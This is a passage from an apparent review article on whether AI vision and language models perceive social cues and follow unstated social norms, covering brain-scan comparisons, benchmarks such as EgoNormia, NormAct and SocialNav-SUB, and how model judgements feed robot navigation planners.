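On average, video models beat image models in the first four of these regions. This may be because they process motion, or because they were trained on Kinetics, a collection of videos of human actions. None of the image models were trained on it. Testing a network trained on stills from Kinetics would help separate the two explanations.

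The advantage was small or absent in the superior temporal sulcus, where none of the 30 best models scored above 0.30. Hand-designed features from an earlier study did about as well, at 0.26 and 0.29. Many vision models reached the noise ceiling in the ventral pathway, so the scanner data were good enough to show a match where one existed. Language models, which had done best on the ratings, did not come first in any region.

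### Asking the model directly

Santavirta and colleagues asked the model in words to rate 138 social features, from "crying" and "touching someone" to "submissive" and "morally righteous", on a scale of 0 to 100. It rated 234 clips, mostly from Hollywood films and about ten seconds long on average, and 468 still images from the same clips. The researchers dropped two features that people never saw in the films. They report 2,254 human raters, each of whom judged only a few features. Every feature had ten human ratings for each clip and still image.

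The title refers to GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, but the published results come from GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. The model could not accept video, so it received eight evenly spaced frames from each clip and a transcript of each clip's speech. The researchers ran every request five times and averaged the answers.

Across all features together, the model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.79 for both stills and clips. That figure benefits from differences between features, since everyone gives higher ratings to common ones than to rare ones. The correlations within single features are more informative:

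| Average correlation within a feature | Stills | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and the average of ten people | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| One person and the average of the others | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Five people and five others | 0.75 | 0.81 |

GPT-4.1 predicted the average human rating better than a single person did on 95% of the features for stills and 85% for clips. This doesn't mean that it perceived more than a person, because individual quirks lower one person's score but largely cancel out in an average, as in FriendBench's majority vote. Compared with groups of five people, the model did about as well on stills and worse on clips.

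The noise ceiling is higher still. Using the five-person correlations in the formula above gives about 0.93 for stills and 0.95 for clips. These estimates are rough because they start from averages over 136 features, but GPT-4.1 is well below both.

People also agreed with each other more about clips than about stills, while the model's score stayed the same. On clips, the features it handled worst included ignoring someone, yelling, whispering and hitting. A transcript doesn't record how loudly someone speaks, and a blow can easily fall between frames that are more than a second apart. Santavirta and colleagues also attribute at least part of the shortfall to the simplified input.

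### Brain maps from the model's ratings

Santavirta and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with brain scans. They took scans of 97 people watching 96 film clips and looked for the places where activity rose and fell with each social feature. For each feature, they made one map from the human ratings and another from GPT-4.1's. Their method differed from that of Garcia and colleagues in that it did not use the model's internal features, which OpenAI does not make available.

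The two maps for each feature correlated at 0.92 on average. The researchers then counted how many features each point in the brain responded to. The resulting maps correlated at 0.95, and both included the superior temporal sulcus.

The overall map is a lenient test, however. The older GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of the clips correlated with people's at only 0.63, compared with 0.79 for GPT-4.1, yet its overall map matched the human one at 0.94. A stricter test is to take the points that the model's ratings linked to a feature and count how many the human ratings also linked to it. The average was 73%, but for "feeling lonely" it was 4%. The maps are useful for neuroscientists, who could get the model's ratings for about $100 instead of spending more than $10,000 on human ones. But as Santavirta and colleagues point out, the maps are not evidence that the model processes a scene as the brain does.

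### Why the two studies disagree

The results are closer than the titles suggest. CLIP averaged 0.58 on Garcia and colleagues' eight ratings. In an earlier version of the GPT-4V paper, under the same title, Santavirta, Wu and Nummenmaa (2024) reported average correlations of 0.61 for stills and 0.53 for clips, and already described the model as human-like. The features and films differ, so these figures aren't strictly comparable. A correlation of about 0.6 looks low compared with a noise ceiling but successful compared with one person's score.

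The rest of the disagreement has several possible causes, and the type of model is probably the most important. Most of Garcia and colleagues' vision models had learned to classify images or match them with text, while GPT-4.1 is a large multimodal model that has also learned from much writing about people. Between the two versions of Santavirta and colleagues' paper, agreement on the same stills rose from 0.61 to 0.74 when they changed the model. Agreement on clips rose more, from 0.53 to 0.74, but the researchers had also increased the number of frames from two or four to eight.

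The test method also affects the comparison. GPT-4.1 can already interpret the word "communicating", so direct questions test what it can report. A vision network needs 200 rated examples to define the word, and its test shows what a simple formula fitted to those examples can recover from the network's internal numbers.

The films also made the task easier for GPT-4.1. Directors and actors work to make a scene's meaning clear, and the film clips were three times as long as the everyday clips and included dialogue. Many of the 136 features, such as lying down or eating, are also visible in a still image. The captions explain why language models did well in a study where vision models did badly.

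To separate these causes, researchers could ask GPT-4.1 or a newer model to rate the 250 everyday clips, without captions, on the same eight scales. If it scored far above CLIP, the type of model and the direct questions would explain most of the disagreement. If it didn't, the Hollywood scenes would be the more likely explanation.

### Newer models in both designs

Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, returned to the everyday clips with newer models. They showed 245 people three clips at a time and asked which was the odd one out, collecting 49,484 judgements. Two clips count as similar in the human data if people often picked the third clip as the odd one out, and in a model if its internal features for the two clips are close. The score, $R^2$, is the square of the correlation between these two sets of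 similarities, measured on 50 clips held out of training.

| Model | Before training on human judgements | After |
|---|---|---|
| MPNet (captions only) | 0.134 | not trained |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (frames and captions) | 0.128 | not trained |
| CLIP (frames) | 0.127 | 0.156 |
| X3D-M (video) | 0.124 | not trained |
| V-JEPA 2 (video) | 0.087 | 0.172 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 (video) | 0.058 | 0.165 |

Before training, captions again came first, but their 0.01 lead is too small to establish an order with 50 test clips. Qwen3-VL-2B, a small video-language model, did no better than captions alone, even though it received both the captions and the frames.

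Garcia and Isik then adjusted less than 2% of the parameters of several vision models. One part of the training took a pair of clips $i$ and $j$ that people had left together and the odd one out, $k$, and penalised the model by

$$\max\{0,\; d(i,j) - d(i,k) + 0.2\}$$

where $d$ is the distance between two clips' features. If the pair is 0.5 apart and the odd one out is 0.6 away, the penalty is 0.1. It disappears once the odd one out is at least 0.2 further away than the partner. A second part of the training matched the overall pattern of distances.

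After this training, both V-JEPA models scored higher than the captions. A version of V-JEPA 2.1 trained on the captions' similarities instead of people's judgements reached only 0.123, so the judgements contained information that the captions did not. Training on people's judgements also raised the model's accuracy at classifying relations in the PHASE films from 55% to 81%, as measured with a small classifier fitted to other PHASE films. But the timing of contacts alone is enough to sort those films.

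V-JEPA 2 achieved a little over a third of the highest possible $R^2$. Garcia and Isik's noise ceiling of 0.213 would put it at 81%, but 0.213 is the square of the reliability, $\rho$, which is therefore about 0.46. A model that matched the underlying judgements exactly would have a correlation of $\sqrt{\rho}$, and so an $R^2$ of about 0.46.

Smaller models gave weaker results when asked directly. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-Aligned Multimodal LLMs for Social and Emotional Understanding of Cartoon Movies*, had Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and LLaDA-V rate three cartoons frame by frame. Groups of 34 and 42 people rated the same cartoons continuously with a joystick. The average correlation between the models' ratings and people's ratings was 0.43 for how pleasant a moment was and 0.27 for how strongly the characters' mental states came across. Cartoons are staged at least as clearly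 as Hollywood films, so clear staging alone doesn't produce high agreement. But these models have only 8 to 12 billion parameters, and they saw each frame without the ones before it. Adding descriptions of earlier frames helped Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 in some cases.

In a November follow-up, *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026), the same group predicted the brain activity of 66 children and young adults watching two of the cartoons. Simple visual features, such as edges and contrast, predicted this activity better than descriptions of the scenes. A model can therefore predict a good deal of brain activity during a social film without representing anything social. The researchers recommend using model ratings to supplement human ones, not replace them.

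### What an average hides

A model can match people's average ratings perfectly without reflecting how much they disagree. Suppose ten people rate how rude a robot's approach looks, from 0 to 10. For one clip they all answer 5, and for another, five answer 0 and five answer 10. A model that answers 5 for both clips matches the average each time, but its rating doesn't show that half the raters found the second approach extremely rude. Garcia and Isik acknowledge that their pooled judgements smooth over such differences. They also recruited all their participants through one American university platform.

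Correlation also ignores the level of the ratings. If people rate the tension in three scenes as 1, 2 and 3, and a model rates it as 6, 7 and 8, the correlation is perfect. But a robot that used the model's ratings and slowed down whenever tension exceeded 5 would slow down in all three scenes. Huang and colleagues found this kind of offset in Qwen3-VL and LLaDA-V, which tended to give higher ratings than people, especially for mental states. GPT-4.1 gave lower ratings than people for features that people saw only faintly, which matters because robots often have only faint signs to rely on.

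An average across features can hide a low score on one that matters. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.74 on film clips, with 0.93 for crying and 0.27 for ignoring someone. A robot in a hospital corridor will seldom need to detect crying, but it will often need to know whether a nurse is ignoring it or waiting for it to pass.

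## Choosing acceptable actions in everyday scenes

A robot that correctly infers a nurse is waiting for it to pass still has to choose what to do. It could drive through at once, slow down first, or wait until her colleague has also made room. Some researchers test this kind of choice by showing a model a scene and asking what someone in it should do next. Others give a planner an ordinary goal without mentioning any social norm, then check how it behaves while pursuing that goal.

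### Picking the best action from a list

*EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 questions about 1,077 clips filmed with wearable cameras. In one clip, someone's boot is stuck in the mud. The model must choose what the camera wearer should do next: step into the mud to help, keep a distance and offer encouragement, go to dry ground and let the other person hold on, take another route, or "none of the above". The right answer is to help from dry ground, because the wearer might get stuck too. The model then chooses the best justification from another list of five and, in a third task, marks every sensible action.

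An AI model wrote the options. To make the wrong ones tempting, it changed details of the situation and proposed actions that would fit the altered version. Rezaei and colleagues removed questions that models could answer without the clip, and two people checked each remaining answer.

| | Action and justification both right | Action right |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with video | 53.9% | 61.4% |
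| GPT-4o, with video | 39.8% | 45.1% |
| o3-mini, with a written description | 41.5% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, question only | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| Same option every time | 25.3% | 25.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model in this version, and without the clip it did little better than always choosing the same option. But o3-mini, which received no images and used only another model's description of the scene, scored higher than GPT-4o. Many of the questions therefore don't depend on how anyone moves. The models given video received one frame per second, with all the frames combined into a single image.

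*EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used 543 of the set's questions in which someone besides the camera wearer is present. Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model, chose the right action 66.9% of the time. GPT-4o scored 56.7% on the same questions, well above its 45.1% on the full set, so the selection or the way of asking probably made the task easier. It is therefore unclear how much of Gemini's higher score reflects progress.

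Jung and colleagues then replaced "none of the above" with an action that another person in the clip was doing. Gemini 3 Flash chose that action 51.6% of the time, and its accuracy fell to 32.4%. When the replacement action came from an unrelated clip, accuracy fell only to 62.6%, so the model was choosing the first action because it appeared in the clip.

Some of those choices may have been defensible, because doing what others do is often polite. Jung and colleagues therefore wrote 1,000 new questions about photographs in which copying would clearly be wrong. In a view from behind home plate at a baseball game, for example, the right action is the umpire's, because someone else is already batting. GPT-5.4 got 66.1% right, while one person who answered 200 of the questions got 94.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% when the right action was passive, such as watching or listening, but only 50.9% when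 it was active. A general preference for passive answers could explain part of that difference. A planner that copies people might respond to the nurse's step back by making the robot back away too, so nobody would get through.

### Errors of seeing and errors of reasoning

Rezaei and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning on 100 questions to find out why they chose the wrong action. They attributed more than 70% of the errors to reasoning about norms and less than 25% to perception. Most often, the model chose an action that made little sense in the situation. In other cases it recognised the relevant norms but prioritised the wrong one. This second kind of error made up a larger share of the stronger model's mistakes, and a still larger share of people's.

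The division between failures of perception and failures of reasoning depends on what counts as perception. In one clip, people are moving furniture and need help, but o3-mini concluded from the description that they were playing. Rezaei and colleagues count such misinterpretations as failures of reasoning, so the 70% they attribute to reasoning probably includes many failures to read social meaning. Written reasoning is also an imperfect record of how a model reached its answer. If a gesture fell between two frames, it would be missing from the model's reasoning, and a reader could mistake the resulting error for poor judgement.

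### One goal and two routes

When a model is asked to choose what someone should do from a list, the question signals that behaviour matters and the options suggest what to consider. A robot sent to fetch something gets neither cue. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026), first posted in June, tests whether planners follow norms that nobody has mentioned. It uses 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. In every scene, the planner can reach its goal in an acceptable or an unacceptable way. For instance, it can get to a bin across the road by using the crosswalk or by walking straight through the traffic lanes.

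The planner receives a first-person picture, a copy with each object numbered, its goal, and a list of 18 possible actions, including moving to an object, picking it up, speaking to someone and resting. The planner writes a sequence of actions, the simulator carries them out, and the planner gets a new picture. An episode lasts at most three rounds.

Two sets of rules then score the whole sequence, one for the goal and one for the norm. If $g_i$ is 1 when the planner reaches the goal in trial $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $n_i$ does the same for the norm, the share of trials in which it manages both is

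$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, n_i$$

A planner that crosses the road in the wrong place therefore gets no credit for the norm, even if it arrives safely. Zhao and colleagues confirmed that every scene has at least one solution that satisfies both sets of rules.

They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro as planners on all the scenes. Without any hint about norms, the three models reached the goal in 67.4% of the 1,650 trials, kept the norm in 24.7%, and did both in 20.3%. When the models reached the goal, they kept the norm only about three times in ten. The most common outcome, in 779 trials, was to reach the goal and break the norm.

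This test measures whether a planner detects the evidence for a norm and changes its plan accordingly. The evidence is something like a line of people, a running tap or a bedroom on the way to a lost ball, which a single picture can show. The planners received only still views, so the test does not isolate motion.

### Three levels of hint

Zhao and colleagues repeated every trial with two kinds of hint, a broad one that names a general kind of norm and a specific one that states the rule. The scene, goal and list of actions stayed the same.

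| Hint | Example for crossing the road | Norm kept | Goal reached and norm kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing beyond the goal | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| Broad | "Please follow traffic rules" | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| Specific | A reminder to use the crosswalk | 63.8% | 50.6% |

The broad hint doesn't mention a crosswalk, so the planners must have inferred part of what to do. Without a hint, they evidently didn't use all the relevant knowledge they had. But even with the exact rule, they broke the norm in more than a third of the trials.

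The effect of the hints varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | Norm kept, no hint | Norm kept, broad hint | Norm kept, specific hint | Both, no hint | Both, specific hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving way to someone | 38.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% | 38.0% | 97.0% |
| Staying out of a private room | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% | 0.7% | 47.3% |
| Putting a mop back after use | 0.0% | 10.7% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
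| Crossing the road | 37.3% | 42.7% | 38.7% | 27.3% | 29.3% |
| Not interrupting a conversation | 68.7% | 74.0% | 92.7% | 56.0% | 42.7% |

In the last task, the planner is lost and has to ask for directions. Some people nearby are talking to each other, and another person is free. The norm is to avoid interrupting the conversation, and a planner that speaks to nobody is scored as keeping it. With the specific hint, the planners kept the norm in 92.7% of trials, but they both kept it and reached the goal in only 42.7%. So in half of the trials, they interrupted nobody but failed to ask the person who was free.

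Zhao and colleagues found this pattern more generally when they used GPT-4o mini to sort the failures by cause. Failures to infer the norm fell from 47.3% of all trials without a hint to 12.5% with the specific hint, while failures to balance the goal and the norm rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. These labels are approximate. One of the researchers checked 120 of them, with each label visible, and agreed with 97.

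### A queue at the pickup point

In the queue task, the planner has to fetch a brown toy bear from a delivery pickup point where several people are standing in line. Walking straight up and taking the bear is unacceptable. The norm requires the planner to go to the end of the line before seeking service, which it could do by moving to the last person in line, pausing there, and then going for the bear.

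With no hint, the three planners followed the norm in 14 of the 150 queue trials (9.3%). The broad hint raised this to 35.3%, and the specific hint, "Please follow social order and do not cut in line", raised it to 32.0%. The difference between the two hints is only five trials, so it may be due to chance. Whenever the planners joined the line, they also reached the goal.

A planner told not to cut in line still does so two thirds of the time, possibly because its list of actions doesn't include joining a queue. To join one, it has to work out which person is last, find that person's number in the second picture, and use a general action for moving to an object. If it goes to the pickup point and waits there instead, that counts as a failure. The score may therefore partly reflect how hard it is to express the right intention with the available actions.

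Zhao and colleagues tried three other kinds of help, only with Gemini 3 Pro. The first was a short description of the relevant evidence. For this task, the description was that several people are standing in an ordered line near the pickup point, with no mention that the planner should join them. The second was a set of five general norms retrieved from a database. The third was a hint from NormPredictor, a small model they trained to suggest which norm applies based on the picture and the goal.

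NormPredictor identified the right norm in 34% of the queue scenes, and Gemini 3 Pro, given its hints, both reached the goal and followed the norm in 18%. Zhao and colleagues don't report separate queue results for the descriptions or the retrieved norms, so those two can be compared only across all eleven tasks combined.

### Describing the scene or looking up the rules

| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro, all tasks | Goal reached | Norm kept | Both |
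|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Broad hint | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Specific hint | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| Description of the evidence | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Five retrieved norms | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| NormPredictor's hint | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro followed the norm almost as often when given the description as when given the rule itself. Once told about the line of people, the planner could usually supply the rule. The way the software finds norms may explain why retrieving them hardly helped. It searches more than 150,000 entries using the instruction, the visible objects and the location. That query can contain "person" several times without indicating that the people are standing one behind another, which is what makes them a queue. Even if the right rule is among the five results, the planner still has to recognise that it applies.

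Zhao and colleagues conclude that identifying the relevant evidence is harder for planners than knowing the norms. The results fit that conclusion, but the comparison favours the descriptions over the retrieved norms. People who knew the relevant norm wrote the descriptions and included only what mattered. The description of the private room even includes an instruction to consider whether to enter. Nobody checked, however, whether the five retrieved norms were relevant. A fairer comparison would use a neutral description of everything in view and make sure that the right norm was among the five.

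Retrieval worked better for Rezaei and colleagues. When they gave GPT-4o five solved examples from clips similar to the one in question, its score rose from 39.8% to 49.2%. With five random examples, it scored 41.3%. A solved example connects a situation with an action, whereas a model given a general rule has to make that connection itself.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether models mainly fail at seeing or at reasoning, but much of the disagreement may be about how each separates the two. A planner can detect three people in front of a counter without treating them as a queue it should join. Rezaei and colleagues would probably call that a failure of reasoning, while Zhao and colleagues describe it as a failure to identify relevant evidence.

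NormPredictor's results suggest that a model can learn to find such evidence, at least in familiar situations. It identified the right norm 67.3% of the time across all tasks. But Zhao and colleagues trained it on 1,100 generated images of the same eleven tasks, so it mostly had to recognise which of eleven known norms applied. When it received the goal without the picture, Gemini 3 Pro still followed the norm in 36.7% of trials, more than with no hint, but it both followed the norm and achieved the goal in only 15.8%.

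### Knowing what someone can see and acting on it

Planners also fail to use what they know about other people. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested the nine models that had described the animated triangles on the Director Task, which psychologists developed for people. In one scene, a model sees a small, a medium and a large block on a table. A partition hides the large block from the director, a figure on the far side. If the director asks for the largest block to be moved, the right choice is the medium one, because it is the largest the director can see.

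The models correctly identified which blocks the director could see 71.3% of the time, but chose the right block to move 12.0% of the time. In 77.8% of cases, they chose the block hidden from the director. Gemini 3 Pro chose the right block in all twelve scenes. Among the other eight models, the only correct choice was one by Claude Opus 4.7.

The two questions were in separate requests, so a model choosing a block didn't have its own answer about visibility to refer to. When the models were asked in a single request what the director could see and then which block to move, the average rose to 59.3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from none right to all twelve, but GPT-5.4 still got none. Like the hints in NormAct, the first question led most of the models to use an ability they had but didn't use unprompted.

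To check that the models could see the blocks and follow the instruction, Zhang and colleagues removed the partition. All seven models tested this way chose the right block in every scene. People have a similar gap between knowing what someone else can see and using that knowledge. In earlier studies with comparable questions, the gap was about 44 percentage points for adults and 59 to 72 for children and adolescents, compared with 59 for the models. The models also had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. Several did better when they could reason first, so a planner that reasons before acting might do much better than 12%.

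In *ALIVE-World*, a simulation from November 2026, the characters react to what a model does. In *From Vision to Interaction*, Xu, Qin and colleagues (2026) used it to test twelve models as a seller in a clothes shop or a participant in a group discussion. They measured separately whether a model recognised the characters' gestures and positions, inferred their feelings and intentions, and changed their attitudes. They report a bottleneck between perceiving social cues and intervening well. The characters were AI-driven, and their internal states correlated at about 0.72 with human judgements, so a tactic that works on them may not work on people.

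### Whose norms the answer keys encode

All the annotators who checked EgoNormia's answers were from the United States, although its clips show a range of cultures. NormAct has one set of rules for each task. For example, a planner visiting a friend's house must ask for a drink rather than take one. Some hosts would expect this, but others would expect a friend to go to the fridge. EgoNormia and NormAct both acknowledge that norms differ between cultures and communities. A model's score therefore measures its agreement with one group's expectations. To find out how much this matters, researchers could have people from several countries answer the same questions and report how well each model agrees with each group.

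People also disagree for reasons that have little to do with culture. In *NoRA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), new annotators reviewed EgoNormia's answers and frequently disagreed with them, often because the answers neglected safety or coordination. For a clip of someone mowing a lawn, EgoNormia's answer was to rake up the clippings, but the new annotators thought the person should finish mowing the current strip.

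For their own test, Li and colleagues had annotators write down what they could see, the reasons for acting that followed from it, and every action those reasons supported. The 190 clips averaged more than three reasonable actions each. When two people annotated the same 20 clips, their agreement was 0.81 on the list of reasonable actions but only 0.61 on the one they would choose.

Models have to produce the same three things. Their score for a clip is

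$$R = (Q_A \cdot Q_F \cdot Q_S)^{1/3}$$

where $Q_A$ measures how well the proposed actions match the annotators', $Q_F$ does the same for the visible facts, and $Q_S$ measures whether the right facts and reasons support each action. A weakness in any of the three lowers the score sharply. Scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 give 0.4, while their ordinary average would be 0.57. GPT-5.2 had the highest score of the twelve models in the June 2026 comparison, at 0.385.

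People also scored low. Three people who had not seen the reference answers each wrote one action per clip for 30 of the clips, and their average match with the annotators' actions was 0.257. When the models chose a single action, their averages over all the clips ranged from 0.281 to 0.386. The conditions differed too much to conclude that models choose better than people. The human result suggests that a low score often means the action was reasonable but was missing from the annotators' list or worded differently.

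People's score of 92.4% on EgoNormia therefore depends partly on being given options. They can recognise the intended answer among five, even if many would have thought of something else. But disagreement over norms doesn't explain why the models did so much worse with the same options, since people usually chose the answer the annotators intended.

### Is it fair to leave the norm unsaid?

People seldom spell out norms when they ask for something. Someone sending a colleague to collect a parcel, for example, wouldn't usually add that there may be a queue. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues argue in *Where Norms and References Collide* that robots will need such unstated expectations even to understand what people are referring to. Giving a planner only a goal and leaving the norm unsaid is therefore realistic for a robot that takes requests from the public, even though the planner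 could be said to have done its job when it reaches the goal.

Testing without hints is less realistic in assuming that the robot's developer would also say nothing. A company could instruct every planner to behave as a considerate person would. Zhao and colleagues come close to testing this with their broad hints, but in each hint they name the kind of norm that matters in that scene. Using a single instruction for all eleven tasks would better test a finished product, and compliance would probably fall between the 24.7% without a hint and the 43.9% with a broad one.

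The format of NormAct may also discourage some acceptable behaviour. After each round, the planner decides whether the task is complete, and the episode ends if it decides that it is. Three of the tasks need an extra action after the goal is reached (turning off the tap, putting back the mop or washing the bowl), so a planner that stops at the goal can't follow the norm. Without hints, the planners followed the norm in 7.1% of trials on these three tasks and 31.3% on the other eight. Early stopping may therefore have lowered the overall figure, but compliance was also low on the tasks that needed no extra action.

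NormAct has no human score, which would help show how fair the test is. To get one, people could control the same simulated body with the same pictures, goals and 18 actions. If they joined the queue nearly every time without a reminder, the planners' 9.3% would be a clear failure to apply an ordinary norm. If they often walked straight to the bear because they took the task for a video game, the instructions would partly explain the planners' low score.

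## Robots and vehicles moving among people

The planners that cut in line had only a still picture to interpret, but a robot in a crowd has to choose what to do while the people around it keep walking. Researchers have asked models questions about video from such robots, connected models to robots, and asked people how it felt to be near the robots. Driverless cars provide a different kind of evidence, because regulators record some of their mistakes.

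### Sixty walks across a campus

In *SocialNav-SUB*, Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025) used video from robots that people had steered by remote control around a university campus. They picked 60 difficult scenes with up to 13 pedestrians, who often blocked the robot's way, and took a 2.5-second clip from each. The models received ten frames per clip, with a numbered circle on each pedestrian, and a bird's-eye drawing of everyone's positions, which tracking software had estimated from the video.

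The 4,968 questions ask about positions (is person 2 ahead of the robot or to its left?), movement (did person 2 end up closer?) and social relations (is the robot avoiding, overtaking, following or yielding to person 2, or not considering them?). At least five people answered the questions for each scene, using the same pictures. They often disagreed, so Munje and colleagues scored the models by their probability of agreement with people:

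$$\text{probability of agreement} = \frac{1}{Q} \sum_{q=1}^{Q} \frac{m_q}{n_q}$$

Here $Q$ is the number of questions, $n_q$ is the number of people who answered question $q$, and $m_q$ is the number of them who gave the same answer as the model. If four people say the robot is avoiding person 2 and one says it is following person 2, "avoiding" scores 0.8 and "following" scores 0.2. A model that always gave the most common human answer would get the highest possible score across all questions, 0.74.

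| | All questions | Positions | Movement | Social relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common human answer | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| o4-mini | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Average person | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
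| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

The answers from OpenAI's o4-mini matched people's answers slightly more often than people's answers matched each other, but a few hand-written rules did better still. The rules use only the tracked positions, not anyone's face, posture or gaze. If a pedestrian's path crosses the straight line from the robot to its goal, the rules' output is that the pedestrian affects the robot and the robot avoids the pedestrian.

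### Why the best models did well on social questions

Both o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 scored higher on social relations than on positions or movement. It would be surprising if the models understood how people were interacting but not where those people were going, and their answers suggest a simpler explanation.

In a crowd, most pedestrians have no effect on the robot. When asked how the robot was acting towards a particular person, o4-mini chose "not considering" 84% of the time, and in nearly all of those cases at least one human had given the same answer. It seldom chose "yielding to", and no human had agreed with 57% of those answers. GPT-4o chose "avoiding" for more than half of the pedestrians, and no human had agreed with almost half of those answers. Much of the difference between the two models' social scores could therefore come from how readily each model judges that a pedestrian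 is affecting the robot.

LLaVA-NeXT-Video scored only 0.05 when asked where a person was at the start, but 0.79 when asked whether the robot affected that person's movement, which matched the hand-written rules. The model may have answered "no" almost every time. Munje and colleagues don't report what a model would score by always giving the same answer, so it's unclear how much of the social score depends on understanding the scene.

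The movement questions asked whether a pedestrian ended up closer to the robot, further away or at about the same distance, and people disagreed about what counted as the same. The average person scored 0.46, o4-mini 0.45 and the rules 0.48, so o4-mini's low score is weak evidence that it fails to perceive motion. The evidence is stronger for Gemini 2.0, which scored 0.31, slightly worse than the 0.33 expected from guessing.

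### Better information about the scene

Munje and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.0 would answer social questions better if it had better answers about positions and movement. They gave it the most common human answers to the questions about positions and movement. Its score for judging whether a person affected the robot rose from 0.64 to 0.78, and its score for identifying what the robot was doing about that person rose from 0.51 to 0.60. Knowing that someone is in the way almost determines whether they affect the robot, but smaller gains remained after the researchers accounted for this.

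They also asked models to choose the robot's next position from several marked on the picture and counted a choice as correct if it matched where the human operator had gone.

| Information given with the picture | o4-mini | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 37% | 34% |
| Random answers about the people | 31% | 35% | 32% |
| The model's own answers | 39% | 41% | 37% |
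| The most common human answers | 46% | 47% | 42% |

Accurate information helped all three models, but they still disagreed with the operator more than half the time. The percentages are consistent with 57 scenes and five runs per model. If so, o4-mini's ten-point gain comes from about six scenes. The human answers also covered whether the robot should avoid, follow or yield to each person, so they contained part of the decision. A model that disagreed with the operator was not necessarily wrong, since passing on the right could also be acceptable when the operator passed on the left.

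*From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026) allows for several acceptable routes. Experts drew three or four possible paths on each of a set of still images, and 54 people chose the one they would take. The researchers then gave each image to an AI model that takes in pictures and text, and had it choose a path twelve times. For most images, the model's two most frequent choices included the path that most people preferred. But two paths picked at random would include it two thirds of the time when there are three paths and half the time when there are four, so the result is weak evidence that the model can predict which paths people prefer.

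### Personal distance and other norms of walking

The operators and volunteers were following norms that people rarely put into words. Pedestrians leave each other some personal space, avoid cutting in front of one another, and make it clear where they are heading so that others can adjust. Cai and colleagues call this last norm legibility and distinguish it from predictability. A robot that moves towards the left wall well before it meets someone shows which side it will pass on. If it keeps to the middle until the last moment, its path may be efficient, but the other person has to guess which way it will go.

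A fixed minimum distance captures only part of this. In one-on-one trials with a mobile robot, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, compared pedestrians' reported comfort with measurements of the encounter. Two of the measurements they used to predict comfort were the smallest distance between person and robot, and the smallest projected time to collision. In the simplest case, when the two are heading straight for each other, that time is

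$$T = \frac{d}{v_{\text{person}} + v_{\text{robot}}}$$

where $d$ is the distance between them and the $v$ terms are their speeds. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second towards a robot moving at 0.6 will reach it in one second from two metres away. If the same robot travels beside the person at the same speed, two metres apart, they will never collide. The distance is the same in both cases, but only the head-on approach calls for someone to react.

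Jafari and colleagues found moderate correlations between comfort and most of the measurements. A robot can therefore make people more comfortable without knowing what they intend, although distance and timing leave much of their comfort unexplained. The hospital corridor, for example, might be too narrow for two metres of clearance, and the nurse will probably mind a closer pass less if she has just stepped aside to allow it.

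### Turning a judgement into a cost

A system called VLM-Social-Nav, which Cai and colleagues describe, shows how a model's judgement can affect a robot's path. The model receives a camera image and instructions about social navigation, and recommends how the robot should move. Software converts the recommendation into a penalty for each possible action $a$ and adds it to the penalties that an ordinary planner already calculates:

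$$J(a) = J_{\text{goal}}(a) + J_{\text{obstacle}}(a) + w\,J_{\text{social}}(a)$$

The planner picks the action with the lowest total penalty, and the weight $w$ determines how much the model's output counts. Suppose that driving between the nurses has a penalty of 1 for slow progress and 2 for nearby obstacles, while waiting has penalties of 5 and 0. If the model infers that the nurse is making room, it adds nothing to either action, and the robot drives through because 3 is lower than 5. If the model infers that she is about to leave, it adds 4 to driving through, which raises that total to 7, so the robot waits.

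A conventional controller still makes the final decision, as Cai and colleagues recommend, so a misjudgement by the model is more likely to make the robot behave rudely than to cause a collision. That protection depends on the robot detecting people and predicting their paths correctly. On a separate data set, the tracking software in SocialNav-SUB placed people an average of 67 centimetres from their true positions, which would use up much of a one-metre safety margin.

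### How far people walk while a model is thinking

A model that takes in images and text typically takes from a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds to respond, according to Cai and colleagues. A robot moving among people needs about ten control updates a second, so its controller has to reuse each response for multiple updates.

If a model takes $L$ seconds per image and starts on a new image as soon as it has finished the last, each response is already $L$ seconds old when it arrives. It is almost $2L$ seconds old by the time the next response replaces it. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers these distances in the meantime:

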